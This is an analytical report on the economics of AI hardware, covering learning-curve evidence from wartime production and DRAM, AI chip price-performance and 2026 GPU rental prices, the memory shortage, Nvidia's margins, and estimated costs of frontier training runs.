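A good forecasting record would still not show that production causes the fall in cost. One problem is that cheaper goods sell more. If cost falls for some outside reason, production rises in response, and the usual plot of cost against cumulative production looks just like learning. Nordhaus (2014), in *The Perils of the Learning Model for Modeling Endogenous Technological Change*, shows the effect with a simple model, which can be written as two equations:

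μ = a + b · z

z = d + ε · μ

The first equation describes producers. Cost falls at rate μ, partly through progress that would have happened anyway (a) and partly through experience, which depends on the growth rate of cumulative production (z) and the true effect of experience (b). The second equation describes buyers. Demand grows at rate d for reasons unrelated to price, and each 1% fall in price raises purchases by ε%. The model assumes that price equals cost and that everything grows steadily.

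A researcher who plots cost against cumulative production measures neither a nor b, but the ratio

w = μ ÷ z = (a + b · d) ÷ (d + ε · a)

The measured slope w equals b, the true effect of experience, only if there is no outside progress; otherwise it is normally too high. In the extreme case where experience has no effect (b = 0) and demand grows only because the price is falling (d = 0), w = 1/ε. If each 1% fall in price raises purchases by 2% (ε = 2), w is 0.5 and the plot shows a learning rate of 29%, although the true rate is zero.

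Adding a time trend to separate outside progress from experience runs into the same problem as the Nordhaus rule in the hindcasts. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020, *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*) note that some estimates changed by more than a factor of ten when Nordhaus added a time trend to his own data.

Some evidence also suggests that technologies can improve without much production. Funk and Magee found significant improvements in technologies before they reached the market, when there was almost no production to learn from. This shows that progress does not require production, but production may still matter once a product is mass-produced, as AI chips are. Magee and colleagues found in 2016 that costs fell exponentially even in fields where experience did not grow exponentially. But they measured experience by the number of patents issued each year, so the finding is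 only indirect evidence about production.

Others accept the link between production and cost but explain it differently. Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen (2000) studied a large chemical producer and found that cost followed experience most closely for products whose manufacturing process the company had done research to improve. They argued that past production shapes what a company expects to sell, and expected sales determine how much research is worth doing. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) describes a similar possibility, that cumulative production indicates the potential profit and therefore how much effort goes into improvement.

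If this explanation is right, extra demand still lowers costs, but it does so through research. An order that nobody expects to be repeated might then do little to reduce costs, while a credible promise of future orders could reduce them before the extra production begins.

### Wartime production

The best evidence on whether production experience lowers costs comes from the Second World War, when the American military bought weapons to meet needs at the front, with little regard to price. Cheaper production therefore caused little of the growth in demand. Production also rose steeply and then fell, so experience and time were less closely correlated than usual.

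Ford began producing the M-20 armoured car in May 1943. Production peaked at 400 vehicles a month that September and had fallen sharply by the following spring, but the labour needed for each vehicle kept falling. That counts against economies of scale as the main explanation for the labour savings, because monthly output was shrinking while experience was still accumulating.

Lafond and colleagues assembled three datasets. The first has monthly labour hours per unit for 152 series, mostly for aircraft but also for ships and Ford vehicles. The second has early-war and late-war costs for 523 military products. The third has price indices for ten branches or groupings of the War Department, seven of which they used in the main calculation. They then estimated how much of the fall in cost was associated with growing experience and how much with a steady monthly trend.

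| Data | Learning rate without a time trend | Learning rate with a time trend | Share of the fall due to the trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours, 152 series | 16% | 14% | 33% |
| Unit costs, 523 products | 7% | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices, 7 series | 12% | 7% | 54% |

The learning rates here are calculated from the study's estimated exponents. Adding the time trend lowers the learning rate in every dataset, as Nordhaus's model implies, but experience still accounts for 40% to 67% of the fall in cost. *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), the journal version, also concludes that experience and outside progress mattered in roughly similar proportions.

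The estimates vary in strength. In the contract prices, the effect of experience is not statistically significant once the trend is included, and it disappears when each series has its own trend. The researchers also left out the branch that bought clothing and other common goods, whose prices rose. The labour data give more stable results, but labour hours are only part of cost, and new machinery may have reduced them more than it reduced total cost.

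The study also required an estimate of how much experience manufacturers had before the war. For aircraft, for example, it put prewar production at 20% of wartime production and applied that figure to every model. Under other assumptions, the time trend often accounted for more of the fall in costs, but its share stayed below about 70% unless the assumptions were implausible.

It is uncertain how far the result applies to AI chips, because most wartime factories built large numbers of a fixed design, whereas chipmakers keep replacing their designs. Products also differed widely despite the even split overall. Some became much cheaper with experience, while others hardly changed in cost. Mishina's study of the B-17 bomber found that productivity stopped improving when production slowed, but Lafond and colleagues did not see this pattern across their data.

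The split still suggests a forecast between those of the two laws. In the earlier scenario of slowing chip sales, price-performance eventually grows 19% a year under Wright's law and 49% under Moore's law. If half of the current improvement comes from outside progress and the rest depends on production, it grows about 33% a year. After five years at that rate, a dollar would buy 4.2 times as much computing speed.

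### Learning by memory chip makers

Semiconductor factories show more directly how experience reduces cost. When a factory starts making a new memory chip, as many as 90% of the chips can be defective. Engineers use the results of each production run to adjust the process, and the share of defective chips can eventually fall below 10%. Since the factory pays to make the bad chips as well as the good ones, the drop in defects alone makes each usable chip much cheaper.

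For years, writers on the semiconductor industry quoted a learning rate of 28%. In *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, Irwin and Klenow (1994) traced the figure to a 1974 magazine article and a 1979 government study, which had only compared average prices with total output between 1964 and 1975. Irwin and Klenow instead used quarterly data on 32 firms and seven generations of DRAM chips from 1974 to 1992.

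The firms did not disclose their costs, so Irwin and Klenow inferred them from prices and market shares. Their model of competition gives

cost = price × (1 − market share ÷ 1.8)

where 1.8 is the assumed percentage rise in purchases when the price falls by 1%. A firm with 36% of the market would have a cost equal to 80% of the price, while for a firm with 9% it would be 95%. As rivals enter and market shares shrink, prices fall even if no one becomes more efficient, and the formula keeps that fall from passing for learning. "Cost" here is net of future savings. A firm may sell a chip for less than it currently costs to make, because the experience gained will lower the cost of later chips.

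The estimated learning rates ranged from 10% to 27% and averaged 20%. Each additional chip a firm made reduced its costs about three times as much as an additional chip made by a competitor. Firms learned as easily from firms in other countries as from firms in their own. For most firms, competitors together made more than three times as many chips as the firm did, so a typical firm still gained more experience from the rest of the industry's output than from its own.

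These results support cumulative production as a measure of experience, with some reservations. Irwin and Klenow had no data on research firms did after production began, so some of the apparent learning may come from research. In 1992, Gruber found no significant learning for DRAM once he included time and current output. *Learning by Doing and Multiproduction Effects Over the Life Cycle* found smaller learning effects after accounting for each firm's other products, and larger effects early in a chip's life.

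The most important finding for AI chips may be that little experience carried over between chip generations. Irwin and Klenow detected a carry-over in only two of the seven DRAM generations, and it was weak. The 20% learning rate therefore describes the cost of making a particular chip, whereas the 38% rate for DRAM in the previous section covers decades and many chip generations. Some of the difference probably comes from new designs and manufacturing processes, which making more of the old chip would not have produced alone.

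Most of the recent gain in AI price-performance also came with a new generation, Nvidia's Blackwell. If AI chips resemble DRAM, producing more of an existing chip would make that chip cheaper, but the next large gain would depend mainly on the research behind its successor. Higher sales could still help pay for that research. A forecast that counts every AI chip ever sold as equal experience would then get the long-run trend roughly right only if research spending and new generations keep pace with sales.

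## What buyers and renters have paid for AI chips

Learning curves describe what a product costs to make, but nearly all the public data on AI chips record what someone paid to buy a chip or rent one by the hour. Buyers got more computing per dollar through 2025, but renters paid sharply more for the same chips in 2026.

### Purchase prices through 2025

The 49% annual growth in price-performance comes from an Epoch AI series covering 24 chips. For each quarter, it divides the computing speed of everything sold by the money spent on it:

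performance per dollar = Σ(speed × units sold) ÷ Σ(price × units sold)

where Σ means a sum over all the chips. A bargain that nobody buys has no effect on the result, and Nvidia's chips dominate because they take most of the money.

In constant 2025 dollars, price-performance rose from about 5.6 × 10¹¹ to 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations per second per dollar between the first quarter of 2023 and the last quarter of 2025. This is a 2.5-fold rise, or 40% a year. The 49% figure is higher because it is the slope of a line fitted to all twelve quarters. Price-performance hardly moved until mid-2024 and then climbed fast, so the fitted line starts about a fifth below the true starting point and rises more steeply than a line joining the first and last quarters.

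Almost all the improvement came from buyers switching to newer chips. Epoch AI lists Nvidia's H100 at $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025, a fall of about 7% a year, and uses a single price for every other chip. The series therefore mainly shows how much better each generation was than the one before. It cannot show whether existing chips got cheaper as factories gained experience with them, the kind of learning Irwin and Klenow measured in memory chips.

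By the end of 2025, the switch to Nvidia's Blackwell generation was nearly complete. Blackwell's GB200 and GB300 accounted for 79% of spending in the fourth quarter, and average price-performance rose only 2–3% from the quarter before. Further growth in price-performance depended on the next generation, Vera Rubin. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) reports that Rubin brought in nearly $20 billion in its first quarter of production shipments, which ended in October 2026. Epoch AI's series ends before those sales.

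The pace looks similar over a longer period. The 37-fold gain per dollar from Nvidia's P100 to its GB300 took roughly nine years, which also works out to 49% a year. The exact match is luck, since a different pair of chips would give a different rate.

### Why price series disagree

Older series show slower progress. Our World in Data reported in a 2025 article on the growth of AI models that computing speed per dollar doubled about every 2.5 years, based on a 2022 study by Hobbhahn and Besiroglu. That is about 32% a year. After five years, a dollar would buy 4 times as much computing at 32% a year and 7.3 times as much at 49%. The two estimates cover different years and chips, but they also depend on how speed and price are measured.

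One choice is the number format. A chip can store each number in 32, 16, 8 or 4 bits, and it works faster with fewer bits. Epoch AI multiplies a chip's operations per second by the number of bits per number, so 10¹⁵ operations at 16 bits count the same as 2 × 10¹⁵ at 8 bits. This works well if halving the bits exactly doubles the speed. A chip with extra circuitry for 4-bit arithmetic scores higher, although a developer who trains at 16 bits gains nothing from it. A series that counts only 32-bit operations understates a chip's performance on AI work, because it leaves out the circuitry that chipmakers have added specifically for AI.

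The price is also uncertain, because most AI chips have no single list price. Epoch AI relies on reported transactions, executives' statements and order values, and takes a geometric mean where it has only a range. Large customers may pay less than its estimates. Its prices cover only the chip or module, not the server, network or building, so they may not reflect a large rise in the cost of a complete system.

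A third problem is that no real workload reaches peak speed. Based on Epoch AI's figures, a GB300 has about four times the peak speed of an H100. Yet SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, reports that Blackwell chips generate 30 times as many tokens per second on frontier workloads as the previous generation, Hopper, did a year earlier. Better software and faster connections between chips probably explain much of the gap. The 30-fold figure is for running finished models, so it does not mean that training became 30 times faster.

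Fourth, the series records Google's and Amazon's chips at procurement cost but Nvidia's at the price customers pay, which includes Nvidia's large markup. Nvidia (2025) reported a gross margin of 73.4% for the quarter that ended in October 2025. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of the goods sold, so Nvidia's goods cost it about 27% of what it charged for them.

In the series, Google's TPU v6e has 5.9 times the H100's performance per dollar at procurement cost, and the GB300 has 2.3 times at market price. If the GB300 cost 27% of its market price, its figure would be about 8.8. Google's chip, which looks two and a half times better in the series, would then look worse. The calculation is rough because it applies a company-wide margin to one product, and Google's cost includes its manufacturing partner's margin. Still, the apparent advantage of Google's chip may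 come entirely from leaving out the designer's profit.

That difference in pricing explains little of the growth over time. In Epoch AI's data, the gain per dollar from early 2023 to late 2025 was 2.8-fold for Nvidia's main chips alone and 2.5-fold for all chips.

### Rents in 2026

Developers who do not own enough chips rent them, usually from large cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft or from neoclouds, which are smaller firms that specialise in GPUs. According to Barkr, which tracks the resale market, H100 rental prices peaked near $8 an hour in early 2024, when chips were scarce. By early 2026 prices had dropped 60–70%.

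Rents then rose again. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. Several companies now track rents, but they measure different things. SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers about one-year contracts. *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026), a Russian news report, gives figures from Silicon Data, which combines prices from about 100 sources. The investor Tunguz quotes spot rents, the going rate for short rentals, from the start-up Ornn. The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* (2026) quotes Liquid Compute, which tracks more than 200 neoclouds. Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (2026) gives the list prices that the neocloud Nebius announced.

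| Chip | Measure | Earlier rent per hour | Later rent per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | SemiAnalysis, one-year contracts | $1.70, October 2025 | $2.35, March 2026 |
| H100 | Silicon Data | Just under $2, January 2026 | Nearly $3, August 2026 |
| H100 | Nebius list price | $3.85, September 2026 | $4.50, October 2026 |
| B200 | Silicon Data | Just under $5, January 2026 | $5.50–5.80, August 2026 |
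| B200 | Ornn, spot | $2.31, early March 2026 | $4.95, late April 2026 |
| B300 | Liquid Compute | $4.55, November 2025 | $7.19, late November 2026 |

All the measures rose, but by different amounts. Ornn's index of rent for the B200, a Blackwell chip, more than doubled in about six weeks, while Silicon Data's rose less than 20% in seven months. Most of the difference comes from the starting rents. Silicon Data put the B200 near $5 in January, and Ornn put it at less than half that in early March. By September, Ornn's figure was $6.38, not far above Silicon Data's.

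Published figures for the rise in rents for the H200, an H100 with more memory, also conflict. In the autumn, Asianet Newsable reported that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) had used Ornn's data to calculate rent increases since January 2026 of 160% for the H200, 120% for the B200 and 35% for the H100. A Russian report on the same research, *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), instead gives 143% for the H200 and 54% for the H100.

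The Russian report seems to have mistaken one comparison for another. Asianet Newsable also mentions that rents were 9% to 143% higher than they would have been if chips lost value steadily over six years. Those are the smallest and largest increases in the Russian report. The H100 figures fit this explanation. Nine months of a six-year life would reduce a rent by 12.5%, and

1.35 ÷ 0.875 = 1.54

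so a 35% rise would leave the rent 54% above the depreciated level. The same calculation gives 197% for the H200, not 143%, so a16z probably started the depreciation line for that chip from a different price or date. The 160% is the better figure for the rise since January.

The two H100 rental prices from mid-October are easier to reconcile. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compares an index of completed neocloud rentals, at $2.74 an hour, with a median advertised price of $3.53. The transaction index gives more weight to large rentals, whose customers can often negotiate discounts. The advertised figure is the median of 36 listings from 34 providers, with small and large providers' listings weighted equally. EconoTimes warns that the two figures are not directly comparable. The transaction price is probably the better guide to the cost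 of a long training run, but a small customer who needs a few chips at short notice may have to pay the advertised price.

Spot rents can be even further from what most customers pay. *How Large is the AI Circle?* (Tunguz, 2026) compares Ornn's B200 spot rent of $8.77 on 20 October with figures from SpaceX, which rents out AI chips. SpaceX's stock market filings imply a negotiated price of $5.27 per GPU-hour and actual revenue of $2.44. Revenue may be below the negotiated price because chips sit idle or customers have not yet started paying the full rate.

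An average price can also change because the mix of chips changes. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) shows that the median advertised rent for the newest group of GPUs rose from $2.12 in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026. But that group includes Blackwell chips, which were barely available in 2024, so much of the rise reflects better products. The median for the group containing the H100 and A100 rose only from $1.35 to $1.60, and the median for the oldest group fell 40%.

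Rents then fell in November. Liquid Compute's B300 figure dropped 7% from the end of October, and Ornn's B200 figure fell 8.8% between 8 and 24 November. NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？*, relaying a report by The Information, describes larger cuts in long-term contracts. One executive said multi-year rents for some of Nvidia's best chips had fallen 30–40% within weeks. The head of another company, Featherless AI, had signed three- to five-year contracts at up to 20% below October's average. At a trading event for GPU contracts, 59% of participants were sellers and 23% were buyers.

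These reports do not show a collapse in rents. CFi.CN's *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026) puts Ornn's B200 rent at $8.92 in early December, 40% more than three months earlier. The deep cuts and the stable index could both be accurate, because the cuts come from a handful of private deals and the index comes from short rentals.

Many of the companies that publish these figures have a financial interest in the market. Newcomer's *Compute Crunch?* notes that a16z's cryptocurrency fund led an early investment in Ornn, whose data a16z used. Ornn also arranges rentals, Liquid Compute wants to run an exchange, and SemiAnalysis helps AI companies find chips. S&P Global Energy, an established publisher of commodity prices, began daily assessments for four Nvidia chips on 1 December 2026. These assessments should help check short-term rents, but they cover only publicly available services, and private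 contracts account for most of the market.

### How rents can rise while chips improve

A newer chip can still be the better deal when all rents are rising. Since October 2026, Nebius has charged $9.50 an hour for a B300 and $4.50 for an H100. The B300 costs 2.1 times as much but has almost four times the peak speed, so it offers about 1.8 times as much computing per dollar. Both rents had risen by about a fifth, so the B300's advantage barely changed.

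What changed was the general level of rents. On Liquid Compute's index, the same B300 cost 58% more in late November 2026 than it had a year earlier. If rents had followed Epoch AI's trend for purchase prices, a unit of computing would have become 33% cheaper. Instead, renting it cost about 2.4 times as much as the trend implied:

1.58 × 1.49 ≈ 2.4

Owners can charge this much because supply adjusts slowly. To offer more chips, a rental company needs processors, memory, servers and a building with enough power, and a shortage of any one delays the rest. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build. Until more capacity opens, customers compete for the existing chips, and the rent depends on what the most eager customers will pay.

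The chip accounts for a small part of current rents. A $43,000 B300 costs about 82 cents per hour if it lasts six years, or $1.64 if it lasts three. The rest of a $7.19 hourly rent pays for the server, electricity, building, staff, interest, idle time and profit. A learning curve that correctly forecasts cheaper chips could therefore be of little use for predicting next year's rent.

Scarce capacity also explains why AI companies hold on to old chips. SemiAnalysis reports that some customers renewed H100 contracts at the rates agreed two or three years earlier, and that others extended theirs through 2028. These renewals kept H100s off the market, so shortages of servers and new chips raised rents for existing chips.

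Meanwhile, the price of using AI models went the other way. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, reports that token prices and GPU rents moved in opposite directions during 2026. For a company that runs models on rented chips,

computing cost per token = rent per hour ÷ tokens generated per hour

If rent doubles while better hardware and software quadruple the output, the cost per token halves. Companies' bills can still rise if they use many more tokens. Mint's *Indian AI startups face margin squeeze* describes start-ups that reported higher bills for this reason. It also says GPU rents had risen 20–70% in a year, which was pushing growing companies into three-year contracts.

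### Production cost and supplier margins

A supplier's gross margin connects the production cost that a learning curve describes with the price that a customer pays:

price = production cost ÷ (1 − gross margin)

At a margin of 75%, a chip's price is four times its production cost. If the margin fell to 70% and the production cost stayed the same, the price would fall by 17%.

Nvidia's gross margin has been too steady for margin cuts to be the main explanation for recent gains in price-performance. It was 74.6% in the quarter that ended in October 2024 and 73.4% a year later. That drop would have lowered prices by about 4.5% if costs had stayed the same, whereas average price-performance nearly doubled in 2025. These figures cover everything Nvidia sells, so margins on individual chips could have changed more.

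Nvidia's margins did not rise much in 2026 either, even as rents rose sharply. Tom's Hardware reports a gross margin of 74.8% for the quarter that ended in October. If costs were constant, that margin implies that Nvidia's prices rose by less than 6% from a year earlier. Nvidia was already keeping about three-quarters of its revenue after direct costs, and most of the extra profit from higher rents went to companies that already owned chips.

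Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026) reports that Nvidia expects a lower margin of 71–72% in the following quarter. At the midpoint of that range, direct costs would rise 13%, from 25.2 to 28.5 cents per dollar of sales. Nvidia could be absorbing part of a rise in component prices, in which case the lower margin would not mean that customers are getting a better deal, as it normally does.

Even Nvidia's costs overstate the cost of production, because they include its suppliers' profits. When a memory maker raises its prices, Nvidia's costs rise even if making the memory takes the same labour, materials and machines as before. To find the production cost of an AI chip, an analyst would need the profit margins of every important supplier.

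### The memory shortage

In 2026, memory became the clearest example of prices diverging from costs. AI systems use high-bandwidth memory, which consists of DRAM stacked next to the processor to supply it with data quickly, and standard types of DRAM such as DDR5 in the rest of the server. SemiAnalysis estimated that contract prices for DDR5 would rise roughly fivefold from a year earlier in the first quarter of 2026, and that prices for LPDDR5, a low-power type, would rise fourfold.

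Even if memory accounts for only 10% of a server's cost, a fivefold rise in its price makes the server cost 40% more. SemiAnalysis found that server makers raised prices by much more than the cost of their components had risen. Some rental companies delayed or abandoned purchases because they no longer expected enough profit, which reduced the number of new chips for rent and pushed rents even higher.

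A fivefold increase is extraordinary by the standards of DRAM's history. In the data from *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, DRAM's cost fell at a continuous rate of 0.446 a year, with a standard deviation (K) of 0.38. A fivefold rise is +1.61 on the same scale, which is 2.06 above the trend, or more than five standard deviations. If shocks followed a normal distribution, this would almost never happen. The earlier data cover DRAM as a whole, and a single contract price can swing more widely, but the comparison still indicates that the error ranges in the second section are too narrow for a market where supply can suddenly run short.

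Much of the fivefold price increase must be extra profit for suppliers, because the cost of making the same memory chip is very unlikely to rise that much in a year. Competition could remove that profit once suppliers produce more. At DRAM's average rate of decline, offsetting a fivefold rise would take about 3.6 years, but a shortage can end much faster if new factories open or demand drops.

Nvidia is preparing for tight supply to last. Its commitments to buy supplies and capacity grew from $119 billion at the end of April 2026 to $279 billion in July and $390 billion in October. Nvidia attributed the latest increase mainly to multiyear memory purchases. It expects to fulfil $203 billion of the commitments in its 2028 financial year. Long contracts could encourage memory makers to expand, but until they do, Nvidia's guaranteed supply leaves less for its competitors.

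Processors are scarce too. SemiAnalysis reports tight capacity in N3, the 3-nanometre manufacturing process of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's processors. A shortage of N3 wafers, the silicon discs on which TSMC makes the processors, limits output even if engineers keep getting more computing from each wafer. Power could later become the tighter limit. S&P Global Energy cites an estimate that the world will need more than 60 gigawatts of additional data-centre capacity by the end of 2030 just to house the GPU servers it expects manufacturers to ship.

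### A temporary shortage or a lasting break

The current shortage may be temporary, as the previous one was. H100 rents fell by more than half after early 2024 as more chips became available. Even after the increases of 2026, the mid-October transaction price of $2.74 was only about a third of the earlier peak. Memory makers now have a strong reason to expand, and many new data centres are due to open. If the shortage is temporary, a forecaster should treat the rise in rents much like the solar price rise of the late 2000s and assume that rents will return toward the old trend.

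Reports suggest that rents for AI chips fell in late 2026. World Journal's *AI開發商後悔租借太多算力 開始轉售彌補損失* describes AI companies reselling computing that they had rented but did not need. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that SpaceX cut its asking price for Blackwell chips from $15.50 to about $11 an hour. Some of the extra supply came from Asian data centres, which tried to sell capacity in the United States after new American export rules stopped them from serving the Chinese customers they had counted on. But Liquid Compute's chief executive says that B300 rents had already started falling in October, before the government announced the rules, so the rules can explain only part of the fall.

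The case for a lasting break depends on demand growing as fast as supply. SemiAnalysis argues that AI tools return five to ten times their cost, so rents could rise a long way before customers cut back. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* adds that open-weight models extend the useful life of old GPUs. It estimates that a company can run such models on rented hardware for $0.12 to $0.35 per million output tokens if the hardware is always busy, which is an optimistic assumption. Both firms benefit from a strong rental market. Still, customers have been willing to renew contracts for old H100s, which is evidence that these chips have kept their value longer than many analysts expected.

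If demand keeps growing, rents could stay high for years while each new chip costs less to make per unit of computing. High rents alone therefore don't show that technological progress has slowed. The learning curve would break only if production costs stopped falling, and rents provide almost no evidence about that.

Data on new chips would help show whether production costs are still falling. They probably are if Rubin offers much more performance per dollar than Blackwell and Nvidia's margin stays near 75%. If performance per dollar stalls while margins rise, suppliers are keeping the gains as profit. A stall with flat or falling margins would be more worrying for the learning curve, because Nvidia's own costs would have stopped improving. High memory prices could explain such a stall, but if they came back down and costs still did not improve, the break from the learning curve would look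 much more permanent.

The number of chip-hours sold is as informative as the rental price, because more supply lowers rents and increases use, while weaker demand lowers both. Occupancy may give the earliest signal, since providers usually keep on-demand prices fixed until they have too many idle chips or too few. World Journal, citing TechCrunch, reported that overall spending on AI had stalled because customers did not use enough additional tokens to make up for lower token prices. If that continues, falling rents would be due more to weak demand than to new supply.

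Long-term contracts contain information about expectations, but they need careful interpretation. MBI Deep Dives' *The Shape of Compute Curve* explains that a market is in "backwardation" when the price today is higher than the price for future delivery, usually because buyers expect a shortage to ease. For GPUs, some discount is normal even without a shortage, because a chip loses value as better ones appear. If a chip's rental value falls 33% a year, the average over a three-year contract is

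(1 − e^(−0.4 × 3)) ÷ (0.4 × 3) ≈ 0.58

times today's rent. Only a discount larger than about 42% would then suggest that buyers expect the shortage to ease. In April 2026, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that some companies were paying more than the current rate to secure chips for longer. The November cuts in multi-year rents are a marked change from that, and they were larger than the fall in spot rents, which suggests that expectations shifted toward the temporary reading.

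A shortage explains the 2026 rents better than a break in the learning curve does. Memory prices rose much too fast for production costs to be the main cause, and the newest chips still offered the most computing per dollar. But the shortage could last several years, given how long data centres take to build and how far ahead Nvidia is buying memory.

If rents are 2.4 times their old trend but resume falling at the old rate of 33% a year, renters will remain a little over two years behind that trend. If the annual improvement in computing per dollar instead drops from 49% to 20%, the gap will keep growing, and after five years a dollar will buy about a third as much as it would have on the old trend. Either outcome would lengthen the wait before developers with smaller budgets can afford a given capability.

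## What frontier training runs have cost

To estimate the cost of a past training run, researchers need to know which chips the developer used, how many and for how long. Developers seldom disclose all three. The most thorough attempt to fill these gaps is *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, a study by researchers at Epoch AI and Stanford University. It covers 41 models released between October 2015 and December 2023, each among the ten most compute-intensive at its release. The leading models of 2026 are several generations newer than those in the study.

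### A cost model for past runs

The study starts with the price of the hardware. Training a large model also requires servers and a network, so the researchers multiply the chip price by about 1.64 to cover the rest of the server and by 1.23 to cover the network between servers. This brings the total for a $30,000 chip to about $60,000. Google does not sell its TPUs, so the researchers estimate a TPU's manufacturing cost and the price Google would charge if it priced the TPU like a comparable GPU, then take the geometric mean of the two.

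To calculate the amortised cost of a run, the study assumes that the hardware's value falls by 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, the rate at which earlier research found that GPUs were improving in price-performance. If next year's chip offers 38% more computing per dollar, a buyer should pay no more than 72% of the original price for this year's chip. In symbols,

value at start = acquisition cost × 10^(−0.14 × years since purchase)

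amortised cost ≈ value at start × (days of training ÷ 365) × 0.14 × ln 10

The last factor, 0.14 × ln 10 ≈ 0.32, expresses the same decline as a continuous yearly rate. The researchers often didn't know the length of the run, only the total chip-hours (the number of chips times the hours they ran), but the formula works just as well with those.

They then add the cost of electricity:

energy cost = electricity price × rated power × average share of rated power × data-centre overhead × chip-hours

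On average, the chips account for 44% of the cost of a run, the rest of the servers for 29%, the network between servers for 17% and energy for 9%. The cost model leaves out the data-centre building, its staff and the cost of acquiring training data.

By this method, GPT-4 cost $40 million to train and Google's Gemini Ultra $30 million, the two highest figures in the study. Costs grew by a factor of 2.4 a year from 2016 (90% interval 2.0 to 2.9). An earlier version with 45 models gave the same rate, according to Epoch AI. The fitted trend accounts for 58% of the variation in cost on a logarithmic scale, so many models lie far from the line.

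As a cross-check, the researchers multiplied each model's chip-hours by the historical price of renting the same chips from a cloud company. With this method, costs grew 2.5× a year (2.1× to 3.1×) and were about twice as high on average. Public rental prices include the cloud company's profit, while most frontier developers own their hardware or negotiate private rates. The agreement on growth supports the hardware prices but doesn't test the chip-hour estimates, which both methods use.

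### Amortised cost and the cost of entry

Suppose a developer buys 100,000 chips at $30,000 each, a year before a 90-day run. The acquisition cost is $3 billion. When the run starts, the chips are worth

$3 billion × 10^(−0.14) ≈ $2.17 billion

and the amortised cost of the run is

$2.17 billion × (90 ÷ 365) × 0.32 ≈ $173 million

The developer needs 17 times as much money as the run appears to cost. After the run, it still owns hardware worth about $2 billion, which it can use for experiments, for the next model or for serving customers. If the $30,000 covers only the chip, the study's factors for servers and networking roughly double the hardware bill, to $6 billion, and the cost of the run, to $350 million.

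The study estimates that the hardware used to train GPT-4 cost $800 million to acquire, 20 times the amortised cost of $40 million. Across 40 models, acquisition cost grew 2.5× a year (2.1× to 3.0×).

Acquisition cost better indicates who can enter, because a newcomer must raise the money before it has a model to sell. Amortised cost is more useful for judging whether a model earned back its cost. The acquisition figures are incomplete for a company that needs its own site. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion, with servers making up 60% of the total cost of ownership.

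Renting 100,000 H100s for exactly 90 days at October 2026's transaction price of $2.74 per GPU-hour would cost about $590 million. But suppliers of capacity on that scale usually want contracts lasting years, and a company that signs one takes on most of the financial risk of buying.

The rental figure also shows a weakness in the depreciation rule, which measures only how fast better chips make old ones obsolete. Rents for existing chips rose in 2026, so a developer who used its own H100s for training that year gave up the chance to rent them out at rising prices, and the formula does not count that loss. If chips lose value at the more recent rate of price-performance growth, 49% a year, the amortised cost in the example rises from $173 million to about $198 million. The choice between depreciation and market rent therefore affects the estimate much more than the exact rate of depreciation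 does.

### Why published growth rates differ

Published growth rates for training costs range from 2.4× to 3.5× a year. *Training compute costs are doubling every eight months* (Cottier and Rahman, 2024) gives a rate for the largest AI models equivalent to about 2.8× a year (2^(12/8)). Epoch AI's dashboard gives 3.5×.

| Growth per year | Doubling time | Models covered |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4× | 9.5 months | Top ten at release, all kinds of AI, to 2023 |
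| 3.0× | 7.6 months | The same, without models trained on TPUs |
| 2.8× | 8 months | Largest AI models, as of 2024 |
| 3.5× | 6.6 months | Frontier language models, as of November 2026 |

Over five years, costs would rise 80-fold at 2.4× and 525-fold at 3.5×.

Much of the gap comes from the choice of models. The 41 models include systems such as AlphaZero, Google's game-playing program, while the 3.5× rate is for language models, whose compute has grown 5× a year instead of 4.2×. If chips improved equally for both groups, the annual growth factor for cost would be 5 ÷ 4.2 = 1.19 times as large for language models, or about 2.9× instead of 2.4×.

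The rest comes from growth in the amount of computing a dollar buys. If compute grew 4.2× a year and cost grew 2.4×, compute per dollar grew 1.75× a year, whereas 5× and 3.5× give only 1.43×. The 1.75× figure probably includes a one-off gain from switching to shorter number formats and chips designed for them. Excluding Google's cheap TPUs raises the study's estimate of cost growth to 3.0× (2.4× to 3.7×). This breakdown is approximate because the series cover different years.

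The 2.4× rate is the best documented, but the 3.5× rate is more relevant here because the most expensive runs are now language models. The 3.5× rate falls outside the study's main interval but within the interval for models trained on GPUs. For both rates, researchers had to reconstruct nearly all the costs rather than take them from disclosed bills.

### Runs of 2025 and 2026

Public cost estimates are scarce for training runs after GPT-4. The writer Poleg maintains a chart based on Epoch AI's database, with data to July 2026. It shows that the cost of the most expensive known run has risen about tenfold since GPT-4, to hundreds of millions of inflation-adjusted dollars.

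The compute estimate for Grok 4, the largest known run, allows a rough check. An H100 has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s at 16 bits. At 35% utilisation, 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP takes

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.35 × 3,600) ≈ 400 million chip-hours

or $800 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. Varying the utilisation from 30% to 50% gives $940 million to $560 million. Since rental prices gave about twice the amortised cost in the 2024 study, the amortised figure would be near $400 million, ten times GPT-4's. The real cost could be higher if much of the run was reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many attempts at a task and learns from their scores. Generating the attempts keeps chips less busy than ordinary training does.

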